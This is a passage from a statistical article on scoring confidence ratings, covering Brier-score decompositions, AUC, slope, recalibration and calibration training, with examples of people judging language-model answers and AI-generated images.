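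Yates calls a closely related quantity the heart of forecasting skill. If an overseer plots confidence against the outcome, with wrong verdicts at 0 and right ones at 1, the difference is the slope of the line that joins the two means. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that it is also the regression coefficient of the forecast on the outcome. Multiplying it by the uncertainty term gives the covariance between confidence and outcome, which for Rater B is 0.095 × 0.21 = 0.02. Yates used the covariance to split the Brier score in a different way from Murphy:

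Brier = uncertainty + variance of confidence + (mean confidence − accuracy)² − 2 × covariance

For Rater B, this is 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.22. The formula needs no bins, so it works well when raters can type any number for their confidence.

Confidence has to vary somewhat to be higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. If B had given exactly 92.9% to every right verdict and 83.3% to every wrong one, the slope would be the same and the variance would be the slope squared times the uncertainty term, or 0.002. B's actual variance is 0.01, and the remaining 0.008 is excess scatter, the variation in confidence among verdicts with the same outcome. Yates interprets this scatter as a response to things unrelated to the outcome. Merkle and Hartman caution that scatter is hard to compare between people because it depends on their covariance.

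Yates's reason for singling out the covariance is that it shows whether a forecaster responds to signs specific to each case, and in the right direction. A forecaster can match the average outcome just by knowing the base rate. To illustrate, Yates asked 38 people to pick the winners of 20 college basketball games and say how sure they were, then scored the event "the home team wins". These are the people with the best score, a score near the middle and the worst score:

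| Forecaster | Brier score | Slope | Excess scatter | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Near the middle | 0.243 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Worst | 0.369 | −0.075 | 0.092 | 0.014 |

The best forecaster had the most bias of the three and a lot of scatter, but a steep slope more than made up for both. The forecaster near the middle could hardly tell home wins from home losses but did fairly well by avoiding extreme numbers. Across all 38 people, the average slope was only 0.074, and confidence varied about ten times as much as the slopes required.

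Yates's formula can give the impression that less variance in confidence is always better, although a rater with no variance has no covariance either. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* therefore regroups the terms into three that can never be negative. With s for the standard deviation of confidence and t for that of the outcomes:

Brier = (s − t)² + 2(st − covariance) + (mean confidence − accuracy)²

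| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance mismatch, (s − t)² | 0.210 | 0.128 |
| Covariance deficit, 2(st − covariance) | 0 | 0.052 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.040 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.220 |

All three terms are zero only for someone who gives 100% to every right verdict and 0% to every wrong one. This version shows that A's constant 70% is penalized, because A's whole score comes from the lack of variation. But an overseer shouldn't use the covariance deficit to measure separation, because it is zero for Rater A, whose confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and positive for Rater B.

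### Where the measures disagree

Each rater in this table gets 140 of 200 verdicts right:

| Rater | Normalised resolution | AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.095 |
| B with the two confidence labels swapped | 0.19 | 0.26 | −0.095 |
| B with confidence corrected to 90% and 50% | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 100% on every right verdict, 99% on every wrong one | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

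Swapping B's labels leaves resolution unchanged, as before, but the AUC falls below 0.5 and the slope turns negative because this rater is more confident when wrong. Yates gives the extreme example of a market analyst whose stocks always rise when the analyst forecasts a 20% chance of a rise and never rise when the forecast is 70%. The analyst's resolution is perfect, and an investor could make a fortune by betting against the forecasts. Similarly, an overseer could recheck the inverted rater's most confident verdicts first.

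Before doing so, the overseer should rule out a misread scale and chance. Seven of Yates's 38 forecasters had negative slopes, but with only 20 games each, none of the slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The last row of the table adapts an example from Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. Confidence ratings of 100% and 99% separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones perfectly, but the rater is far too confident in the wrong ones. Neither measure detects this overconfidence, because the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings and normalised resolution only on how they group the verdicts. In the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the researchers stretched the AI system's cautious probabilities towards 0 and 100% without changing their order. This cut its calibration error from 0.036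 to 0.005 but can't have changed its AUC.

The slope does depend on the size of the numbers. For a perfectly calibrated rater it equals normalised resolution, so a difference between the two indicates miscalibration. B's slope is half of B's normalised resolution because B's stated confidence differs by 20 points between the groups while accuracy differs by 40. Fleming and Lau describe someone who gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one, and say that more diverse ratings would raise the resolution further. But by Murphy's formula the resolution is already at its maximum, and only the slope would rise.

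### Ties and coarse scales

Coarse scales lower the AUC by creating ties, even though the rater knows just as much. The calibrated rater from the previous section, who uses 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% equally often, has a long-run AUC of 0.69. If the form offers only "low" and "high", and the rater ticks "high" from 80% upwards, the share of tied pairs rises from 18% to 51% and the AUC falls to 0.64. If the rater instead ticks "high" for everything above 50%, the AUC falls to 0.60.

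Some psychologists use the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which leaves out tied pairs. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by their sum. For the same rater, gamma rises from 0.47 on the five-point scale to 0.58 on the two-point scale with "high" starting at 80%, even though the two-point scale records less information. Counting each tie as half a pair in the right order avoids this rise.

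Fleming and Lau recommend the AUC over gamma partly because, in theory, a general tendency towards high or low confidence does not affect it. This holds only if the tendency preserves the order of the ratings. On a short scale, a rater who tends towards high confidence gives many verdicts the top rating, which loses the order among them. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested this by recoding people's ratings so that they leaned higher or lower. The AUC was about half a standard deviation higher when the ratings leaned high. An overseer who compares raters by AUC should therefore give them all the same scale, with at least five or six levels.

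### Why accuracy and difficulty matter

All these measures tend to rise when a rater becomes more accurate or the items become easier. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who is right only by luck and so cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

For two-way judgments, accuracy sets a firm limit on how well confidence can separate right verdicts from wrong ones, provided at least half of the verdicts are right at every confidence level. This is a reasonable assumption, since a rater who thought a verdict was probably wrong would switch it. Yates similarly finds it hard to see how people could pick out all their wrong answers to factual questions without knowing the right ones. At best, a rater knows the answer to some items and guesses at random on the rest. Half of those guesses are right, and nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones.

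| Accuracy | Highest normalised resolution | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.94 |

Rater B's AUC of 0.74 is close to the limit for a rater who is right 70% of the time, but far below the limit for one who is right 90% of the time. Dividing resolution by the uncertainty term doesn't remove this dependence on accuracy, as the middle column shows.

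Real data show the same pattern. Rahnev compared people's scores on easier and harder versions of visual tasks with two possible answers. On the easier versions, the AUC was higher by 2.3 standard deviations and the slope by 1.8. Servajean and Servajean tested three AI models on three tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUC and skill at the task.

Mixing easy and hard items can raise both AUC and resolution. In the earlier example, where B's confidence only indicated whether the subject was arithmetic or law, B's AUC would be 0.74 overall but 0.5 within each subject. An overseer who already knows each item's subject should compute both measures separately for each subject.

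Psychologists developed meta-d′ to correct for accuracy. It is the skill at the task that someone with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers divide it by the person's actual skill, d′. A scorer needs this ratio to compare how well raters of different accuracy know their own mistakes, but not to measure how well confidence picks out verdicts to recheck. The method assumes judgments between two options and a particular model of noise, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that even the ratio is not fully independent of accuracy.

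### Which measures to report

For each rater, an overseer should report accuracy, AUC, slope and normalised resolution alongside the calibration error. The AUC shows whether right verdicts tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and the slope shows how much higher on average. Normalised resolution can also reveal patterns that the other two miss, such as a rater who is most accurate at middling confidence. The overseer should also report the number of wrong verdicts, because separation is hard to estimate from only a few mistakes, even in a large sample.

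Rahnev recommends using several measures and at least 100 judgments per person. When he computed each measure separately from odd- and even-numbered trials, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.86 with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50. Scores from different days agreed less well, with a reliability at 400 trials of 0.75 for the slope and 0.42 for the meta-d′ ratio. Stable differences in accuracy may explain much of the slope's higher reliability. These were perceptual tasks, and judgments of AI outputs could well be noisier.

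AUC alone is a poor basis for ranking raters. Dimitriadis and colleagues repeat the statistician David Hand's objection that using AUC as an overall performance score amounts to weighting false positives and false negatives differently for each forecaster. They prefer the resolution term from their own decomposition, and plot it against calibration error with one point per forecaster. In their solar flare data, forecasts from Trinity College Dublin had better resolution than those from the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.052 against 0.035) but a worse Brier score (0.193 against 0.184), because their calibration error was higher (0.034 against 0.007). Ranking by AUC or Brier score alone would hide that trade-off, while the plot shows whether forecasts need recalibrated probabilities or better information.

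## How a rater can be well calibrated and still not know which verdicts are wrong

A rater can be perfectly calibrated while knowing only its average accuracy, as Rater A does when it says 70% every time. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain this by dividing forecasting into two tasks, sorting the cases into groups and assigning a number to each group. Calibration depends only on whether each number matches the share of correct verdicts in its group. The groups can be uninformative, and a rater can even put every case in the same one.

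### Reporting an average

Naming the right average already takes some knowledge. Yates works out the Brier score of anyone who reports the same number c every time, where b is the base rate:

Brier = b(1 − b) + (c − b)²

The second term, the calibration error, is zero only if c equals b. Yates points out that an experienced banker could name a sensible constant for the share of personal loans that end in default, while most people would have no idea.

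Two of the 38 people in Yates's basketball study gave the same forecast for every game, one always saying 50% and the other 60%. Home teams won 65% of the games, so the person who said 60% had a calibration error of only 0.0025 and a Brier score of 0.23. That score was better than most of the group's, although the forecasts didn't distinguish one game from another. Only nine people beat 0.2275, the score for saying 65% every time.

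A rater can also report its average accuracy on each type of task as its confidence. In the earlier example of arithmetic and law, a rater that gave 90% confidence to every arithmetic verdict and 50% to every legal verdict would be calibrated and have some resolution, but its confidence still wouldn't help identify which legal verdicts were wrong.

### Retreating to 50%

People often say 50% when they feel they don't know. Yates asked the basketball forecasters to rate their knowledge of the two teams in each game as good, fair or poor. The less they thought they knew, the closer their forecasts were to 50%, with an average correlation of −0.65 between self-rated lack of knowledge and distance from 50%.

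The forecasters' ratings of their own knowledge were almost unrelated to how well they forecast. The correlation between claimed lack of knowledge and the score for a game averaged −0.007. It was statistically significant for only five people, and four of them scored better on the games they claimed to know less about. Yates notes that his forecasters were amateurs and that professionals might be better at telling when they know something useful.

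The retreat didn't make these people calibrated either. Their average forecast for a home win was about 14 points too low, because home teams won well over half of the games. A 50% forecast is calibrated only when the event happens half the time, so its calibration depends on which event is being forecast. Suppose half of the AI outputs on a list are correct. A rater judges 200 of them, accepts and rejects equally often, and is right 70% of the time either way. The rater feels sure about 100 of the verdicts and gives them 70% confidence, but feels unsure about the other 100 and gives them 50%. If the feeling is unrelated to accuracy, 70% of the verdicts in each group are right.

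This rater is perfectly calibrated when scored on whether the output is correct, since half of the outputs in the unsure group are correct. But the rater's confidence in that group is 20 points too low when scored on whether the verdict is right. An overseer who used only the first score would think the rater was careful and admitted doubt, and would waste rechecks on verdicts that are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

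### Having someone else correct the numbers

An overseer can also calibrate a rater's record after the fact by adjusting the stated confidences, but this leaves the same verdicts in the same groups.

If a rater says 95% on every verdict and is right on 70% of them, an overseer could change each 95% to 70%, and the rater's record would become identical to Rater A's. The corrected record would be calibrated because the overseer knows the rater's overall accuracy, even if the rater knows nothing about which items are hard. Readers of a report that raters are well calibrated should therefore check whether the confidence figures are the ones the raters gave.

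### Calibration on any sequence

A forecaster can even become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject at the start. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game in which an opponent chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who can randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence the opponent picks.

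*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) outlines a proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing how the outcomes are chosen. If Nature must first announce how it will choose them, including any use of chance, the forecaster can calculate the probability of each event, round it to the nearest number on a fixed list, and be calibrated in the long run to within the rounding. Because the forecaster's loss is Nature's gain, the minimax theorem implies that a player who may randomise does no worse by having to choose a strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that does equally well without the announcement.

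The result depends on four conditions:

- The forecaster uses a fixed list of numbers, such as multiples of 10%, so that forecasts repeat.
- The forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast.
- The forecaster randomises. Otherwise, an opponent who could predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry whenever it was higher. In this setting, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, put it, the opponent sees everything except the forecaster's randomisation.
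- There are many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas prove that for calibration to within a fixed tolerance, the error can in general shrink only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Very little randomness is enough for calibration. The method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts, which hides only the last digit from the opponent.

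Few human raters could do this. Most never learn whether a verdict was right before they give the next one, and a few hundred verdicts is a short run. But they don't face an opponent, so a rater with steady accuracy and regular feedback could become calibrated just by quoting the share of their verdicts that had been right so far. The theorem still shows that even a very long calibrated record does not prove that the forecaster understands the subject.

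An overseer can make the test harder by checking calibration within subsets. If 90 of Rater A's 140 right verdicts were on 100 arithmetic items and 50 on 100 legal ones, A's constant 70% would be 20 points off in each subject. But this reveals the problem only if A's accuracy differs between the subsets. Foster and Vohra give the example of a sequence that repeats two dry days and two wet days. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, and also on the odd and even days separately. It is miscalibrated on the days after two dry ones, when it always rains.

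In principle, a forecaster can still pass a calibration test without knowledge, even if the test checks subsets of the cases separately. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that extends this to any countable list of subsets, including every subset a computer program could define. Foster and Hart conclude that expertise should be tested by the Brier score. A forecaster can always drive the calibration error towards zero, but the Brier score stays high unless the forecaster can distinguish cases by their likely outcomes.

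### Is calibration worth having?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration is a poor standard for choosing between forecasters. His argument about the long run builds on Dawid's theorem, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. A coherent forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, and the forecaster updates them as outcomes arrive. Two coherent forecasters can disagree about tomorrow's weather and both be almost certain of their own calibration in the long run. Seidenfeld concluded that the prospect of calibration gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

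He argued that, in the short run, a calibration score encourages people to hide what they know. Suppose a rater gives ten verdicts and privately expects a 90% chance of being right on each of five and a 50% chance on each of the other five. Honest reports have an expected calibration error of 0.034, because the share of correct verdicts in a group of only five will often differ from the stated confidence. Saying 70% on all ten cuts the expected error to 0.017, but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.21. Calibration error on its own is therefore not a proper score, and an overseer who paid raters to minimise it would reward them for behaving like Rater A.

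The main defence of calibration is that it makes numbers safe to act on. Suppose a recheck costs 1 and catches any mistake, while a wrong verdict that goes through costs 4. A recheck is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 25%. Acting on the stated confidence of the two raters, an overseer would recheck all of Rater A's verdicts and none of Rater B's:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
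|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on stated confidence | 200 | 240 |
| Lowest cost with one fixed action for each confidence level | 200 | 140 |
| Regret | 0 | 100 |

Regret is the difference between the two costs. Rater B's 80% understates the risk, so the overseer skips 100 rechecks that would have caught 50 mistakes. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that calibration is equivalent to having no long-run regret in every decision with bounded gains and losses. It also shows that a method calibrated under squared error is calibrated under every other bounded proper score, so the guarantee does not depend on choosing the Brier score.

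This guarantee answers the objection that calibration has no practical value, but it only compares the overseer's decisions with others they could have made using the same groups. With Rater A's confidence, the overseer has no regret but still loses 200, because the confidence gives them no way to choose among the verdicts. With Rater B's, the loss would be 140 if the overseer knew what the numbers meant.

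### People judging a language model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration and AUC separately for people who judged AI answers, and found that a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. Their confidence was scored against whether the model's answer was correct.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which the participants never saw. For multiple choice, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

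In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations with randomly assigned wording, such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". The researchers then picked out the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. The table gives the results from both experiments:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people with ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
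| ECE, people with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people with ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people had much worse calibration error and AUC than the models, and most of their calibration error was overconfidence. On the trivia questions, when people judged GPT-4o's answers, their calibration error was close to GPT-4o's own, but their AUC was no better than when they judged the other models' answers. A scorer who looked only at calibration would have concluded that people judged GPT-4o's trivia answers nearly as well as GPT-4o did.

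The way the questions were selected may explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% on the full set to 55% on the selected one. People who expected its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. But PaLM2's accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 50%, and people's calibration error was largest for that model. The AUCs may be slightly too low because the printed formula gives no credit for ties, which are common when people use round numbers.

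People who felt knowledgeable about a topic didn't do much better than the rest. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the difference could easily be chance. Yates's basketball forecasters also had trouble judging their own knowledge.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". An overseer who gave raters longer explanations and saw their confidence rise could easily mistake this for better judgment.

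Matched wording narrowed the gaps in both calibration and AUC. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" to give good results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.649 and the average ECE was 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations. The gain came from information the model already had. In the multiple-choice experiments, where people also chose their own answers, matched wording did not make those answers more accurate.

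The models are old, but what would happen if someone rescaled these people's numbers does not depend on the model. Here is an invented set of 200 ratings with results close to those for GPT-3.5:

| Stated probability that the answer is correct | Answers | Correct | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 70% | 100 | 46 | 46% |

The ECE is 0.25 and the AUC is 0.59. Replacing 90% with 64% and 70% with 46% brings the ECE to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.59 because the answers stay in the same order. An overseer who rechecked the 100 answers with the lower confidence would find 54 of the 90 incorrect answers, before or after the correction, compared with an average of 45 in a random 100. The correction would stop the overseer from trusting the answers too much, but it wouldn't help them find more of the mistakes.

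### Informative confidence with a large calibration error

Forecasts can also be miscalibrated and still separate the cases perfectly. In another of Foster and Hart's examples, it rains on every odd day and never on even ones, and a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use these forecasts to predict the weather without a mistake, but their calibration error is 0.0625, larger than Rater B's.

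*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports a less extreme case with real people. The researchers showed 136 people 20 pictures each of the kind seen in consumer disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Half were photographs and half were AI-generated. People answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and rated their confidence from 1 (guessing) to 7 (completely certain). Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time. Accuracy rose from about 30% at a confidence of 2 to 82% at a confidence of 7.

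Tan and colleagues describe this confidence as well calibrated, but they report a calibration error of 0.20. That is lower than the 0.32 to 0.54 of the four AI models they tested on the same images, but as large as Rater B's ECE. The rising accuracy shows only that confidence carried information.

The size of the error also depends on how the researchers converted the scale. They turned a rating of c into a probability with this formula:

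probability = 0.5 + (c − 1)/12

A 1 therefore means 50%, a 4 means 75% and a 7 means 100%. The average rating of 5.18 converts to about 85%, 20 points above the actual accuracy, so nearly all of the calibration error is general overconfidence. The labels "guessing" and "completely certain" partly justify setting the ends of the scale at 50% and 100%, but nobody in the study stated a probability, and the researchers chose the even spacing in between.

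The rise in accuracy with confidence could also come from knowledge about types of image. People recognised 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus as synthetic, but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. If they were confident whenever an image had the obvious faults of a weak generator, accuracy would rise with confidence even if they couldn't pick out their own mistakes among images from better generators. The pooled figures may also reflect differences between people, since each person judged only 20 images.

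Tan and colleagues also combined each answer with its confidence to rank images by how synthetic they looked. People ranked a synthetic image above a real one 69% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether they knew which of their verdicts were wrong. The AI model GPT-5.1 scored higher, at 75%, but its verdicts were right 65% of the time at a confidence of 5 and only 29% of the time at a confidence of 7.

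### How to spot an uninformative calibrated rater

The quickest way to check a calibrated rater's resolution is to look at the histogram of its confidence. When a rater is perfectly calibrated, each stated confidence equals the share of verdicts given that confidence that are right, so resolution is the variance of the stated confidence. A calibrated rater who says 65% on half of the verdicts and 75% on the rest has a resolution of 0.0025, about 1% of the uncertainty term of 0.21. A narrow histogram therefore means low resolution, but only for calibrated raters. A miscalibrated rater could say 100% on every right verdict and 99% on every wrong one, which would give it a narrow histogram and the highest possible resolution.

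Another sign is a Brier score no better than the score from reporting the same confidence for every verdict. Rater B also fails this test until someone corrects B's numbers, so an overseer who isn't sure that a rater is calibrated should correct the rater's numbers first, then compare the scores on new verdicts.

An AUC near 0.5 is the most direct sign that a rater doesn't know which verdicts are wrong, but how near it should be depends on the number of verdicts. If a rater's confidence is unrelated to whether its verdicts are right, the AUC for 140 right and 60 wrong verdicts will fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of samples. With 28 right and 12 wrong, the range is about 0.30 to 0.70. Ties make both ranges somewhat narrower. An AUC of 0.59 from one rater with 200 checked verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the rater knows anything about which ones are wrong. The similar figures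 in the study by Steyvers and colleagues are more convincing because each is an average over about 40 people.

A rater who reports the average for each subject can pass all of these checks. The rater who said 90% on arithmetic and 50% on law looks well informed until the overseer scores one subject alone:

| | Rater A | Subject averages, all verdicts | Subject averages, law only |
|---|---|---|---|
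| Confidence levels in use | 70% | 90% and 50% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Brier score of the best constant report | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The same can happen with any other grouping that is visible before the rater gives a verdict, such as output length or the AI system that wrote the output, so an overseer should repeat the checks within those groups.

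## Repairing calibration and improving resolution

An overseer who knows how often a rater was right at each confidence level can recalibrate the rater's stated confidence without the rater's help. For Rater B, changing 100% to 90% and 80% to 50% removes the calibration error and cuts the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.17, but resolution stays at 0.04.

### Recalibration step by step

1. Collect verdicts with known answers. The overseer should pick them at random from the work that the correction will cover, because checking only the items that look doubtful would make the rater seem less accurate than they are.
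2. Fit a map from stated confidence to accuracy. The simplest map uses the share of right verdicts at each level.
3. Test the map on verdicts that played no part in fitting it.
4. Apply the map to the unchecked verdicts, and keep the original numbers so that the map can change later.

The third step matters because B's 0.17 comes from the same 200 verdicts that supplied the 90% and the 50%. If the map comes from 100 verdicts at each level, chance errors in it add only about 0.002 to B's expected score on new verdicts. With fewer verdicts, they add far more. For the perfectly calibrated rater with 40 verdicts over five levels, replacing each level with its observed share appears to cut the Brier score from 0.190 to 0.166, but it would raise the score on new verdicts to about 0.214.

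A small test set also gives an imprecise estimate of the improvement. If the overseer holds back 40 of B's verdicts for testing, the improvement of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.035. A better method is to split all 200 verdicts into five parts, fit the map on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been tested. That cuts the standard error to about 0.016, and the overseer can then fit the final map on all 200 verdicts.

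### Choosing the map

The linear-in-log-odds model corrects every level of confidence with just two parameters. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 90% has 2.20. The model is a straight line on this scale:

log-odds of corrected confidence = slope × log-odds of stated confidence + shift

A slope below 1 pulls every number towards 50%, which suits a rater whose numbers are too extreme, and a slope above 1 pushes them away from 50%. The shift moves all the numbers up or down together. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, fit the two parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. They note that this is equivalent to a form of logistic regression, so ordinary statistical software can do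 it.

For Rater B, the overseer first has to replace 100% with something slightly lower, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. If the overseer uses 99%, a slope of 0.68 and a shift of −0.95 turn B's two levels into 90% and 50%. Two parameters can always fit two levels exactly. With five or six levels, the fitted line smooths out some of the noise, but it will be wrong if the rater's errors don't follow its shape.

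Isotonic regression, which Dimitriadis and colleagues use to merge neighbouring levels, assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It can fit bends that a two-parameter curve misses, for example when a rater is calibrated up to 90% but is right no more often at 100% than at 90%. It also fits noise more closely. If a rater's six most confident verdicts all happen to be right, isotonic regression will set the corrected confidence for those verdicts to 100%.

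How much data each map needs depends on how many numbers it has to estimate. For the perfectly calibrated rater with five levels, these are the approximate amounts that each map adds to the expected Brier score on new verdicts:

| Map | 40 checked verdicts | 200 checked verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A separate value for each level | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Slope and shift | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Shift only | 0.005 | 0.001 |

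A correction is worth making only if it removes more calibration error than it adds. With about 40 verdicts from one rater, the safest choice is usually a shift alone, or a slope and shift from a hierarchical model that also uses other raters' data. With 100 to 300 verdicts, fitting both slope and shift to one rater's data is reasonable. With several hundred, isotonic regression becomes a good option. For a rater like B, who uses only two confidence levels and is far off at both, a separate corrected value for each level would help even with 40 verdicts.

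### Why relabelling can't raise resolution

Resolution depends only on how the verdicts are grouped, so a map that gives every level its own new number leaves it unchanged. The only other thing a map can do is merge levels. Suppose it gives the same number to levels 1 and 2, which hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the verdicts and are right at rates a₁ and a₂. The merged group is right at the weighted average of the two rates, and subtracting the new resolution from the old one leaves:

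loss of resolution = w₁w₂(a₁ − a₂)² / (w₁ + w₂)

This loss is never negative, and is zero only if the two levels were equally accurate. Merging more levels repeats the same step. If an overseer relabelled both of Rater B's levels as 70%, the loss would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04, which is all of B's resolution.

Spreading the predictions out doesn't improve their resolution. Guthrie and Franck developed a method that spreads predictions out as far as possible while keeping a chosen probability, such as 95%, that they are calibrated. It widened the range of a set of ice hockey forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%. The new forecasts look more decisive, but the games stay in the same order, so the AUC is the same.

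The proof applies to maps that use only the stated confidence. Suppose half of B's verdicts at 80% are about arithmetic and right 70% of the time, and the other half are about law and right 30% of the time. An overseer who corrects the two groups separately raises resolution from 0.04 to 0.06, because the subject of the item adds information that B's stated confidence didn't contain.

### Where the repair fails

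Recalibration needs an answer key, and the key may contain mistakes. Suppose each item has two possible answers, and the experts who write the key get one item in ten wrong, regardless of what the rater said. Verdicts that are right 90% of the time will agree with the key only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A calibrated rater would look overconfident, and recalibrating against the key would introduce an error of eight percentage points.

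Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that recalibrating to unreliable labels can worsen calibration against the truth, and that adding items or taking a majority vote may not fix this. If the error rate is known, the overseer can correct for it, here by computing (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. If it is unknown, Hanada and Futami estimate it from several people's labels for the same items. Their method assumes that, given the true answer, the labellers' mistakes are independent of one another and of the confidence under study. This assumption would fail if experts and raters found the same items hard.

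A map can also become inaccurate when the difficulty of the items changes. In the art-history experiment in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), people who had received no training were overconfident by about 19 points on hard slides and five points on easy ones. Subtracting 19 points from all their confidence ratings would have left them about 14 points underconfident on the easy slides. Psychologists call this difference in overconfidence between hard and easy items the hard–easy effect, and *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) reports it in visual tasks too.

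Replacing the AI system has a similar effect. The earlier rater gives outputs an 80% or 20% chance of being correct, and is calibrated when half of the outputs are correct. If a new system gets 80% of its outputs right and the rater responds to correct and incorrect outputs just as before, the outputs rated 80% will be correct 94% of the time and those rated 20% will be correct half the time. Both log-odds rise by 1.39, so the overseer would only have to re-estimate the shift. But if the new system's mistakes are also harder to spot, the slope will change as well.

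Raters change as they learn, get tired or find out how the overseer adjusts their stated confidence. An overseer should therefore check a few random verdicts from every batch, and refit the calibration map when average confidence and accuracy diverge.

### Training people to be calibrated

Researchers have tried to teach calibration with several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback shows people whether each answer was right. Performance feedback summarises how their confidence compares with their accuracy. What Stone and Opel call environmental feedback is instruction in the subject being judged.

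*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the best-known success. People answered 200 two-option general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session, an experimenter gave them their scores and a calibration graph and discussed these with them for five to ten minutes. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the people were already using probabilities well on some tasks before the training began.

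Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *Reasons for Confidence* that calibration error in the first experiment fell from 0.015 to 0.005 and overconfidence from 6.3 to 2.0 points. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 200 answers using five confidence levels would have a calibration error of about 0.005 by chance alone, so there was little left to improve. However, there were only 12 trainees, and Pulford and Colman (1997) point out in *Overconfidence* that they were acquaintances of the experimenters.

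Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested calibration feedback that would be cheap to give to many people. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, people chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and stated their confidence. A control group got no feedback. An outcome group saw whether each answer was right and their percentage correct after each block of questions. A performance group also saw a score for each answer and, after each block, how over- or underconfident they had been. The scores came from the "Practical" rule, a modified logarithmic scoring rule meant to be easier to learn from, which Greenberg (2018) described in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

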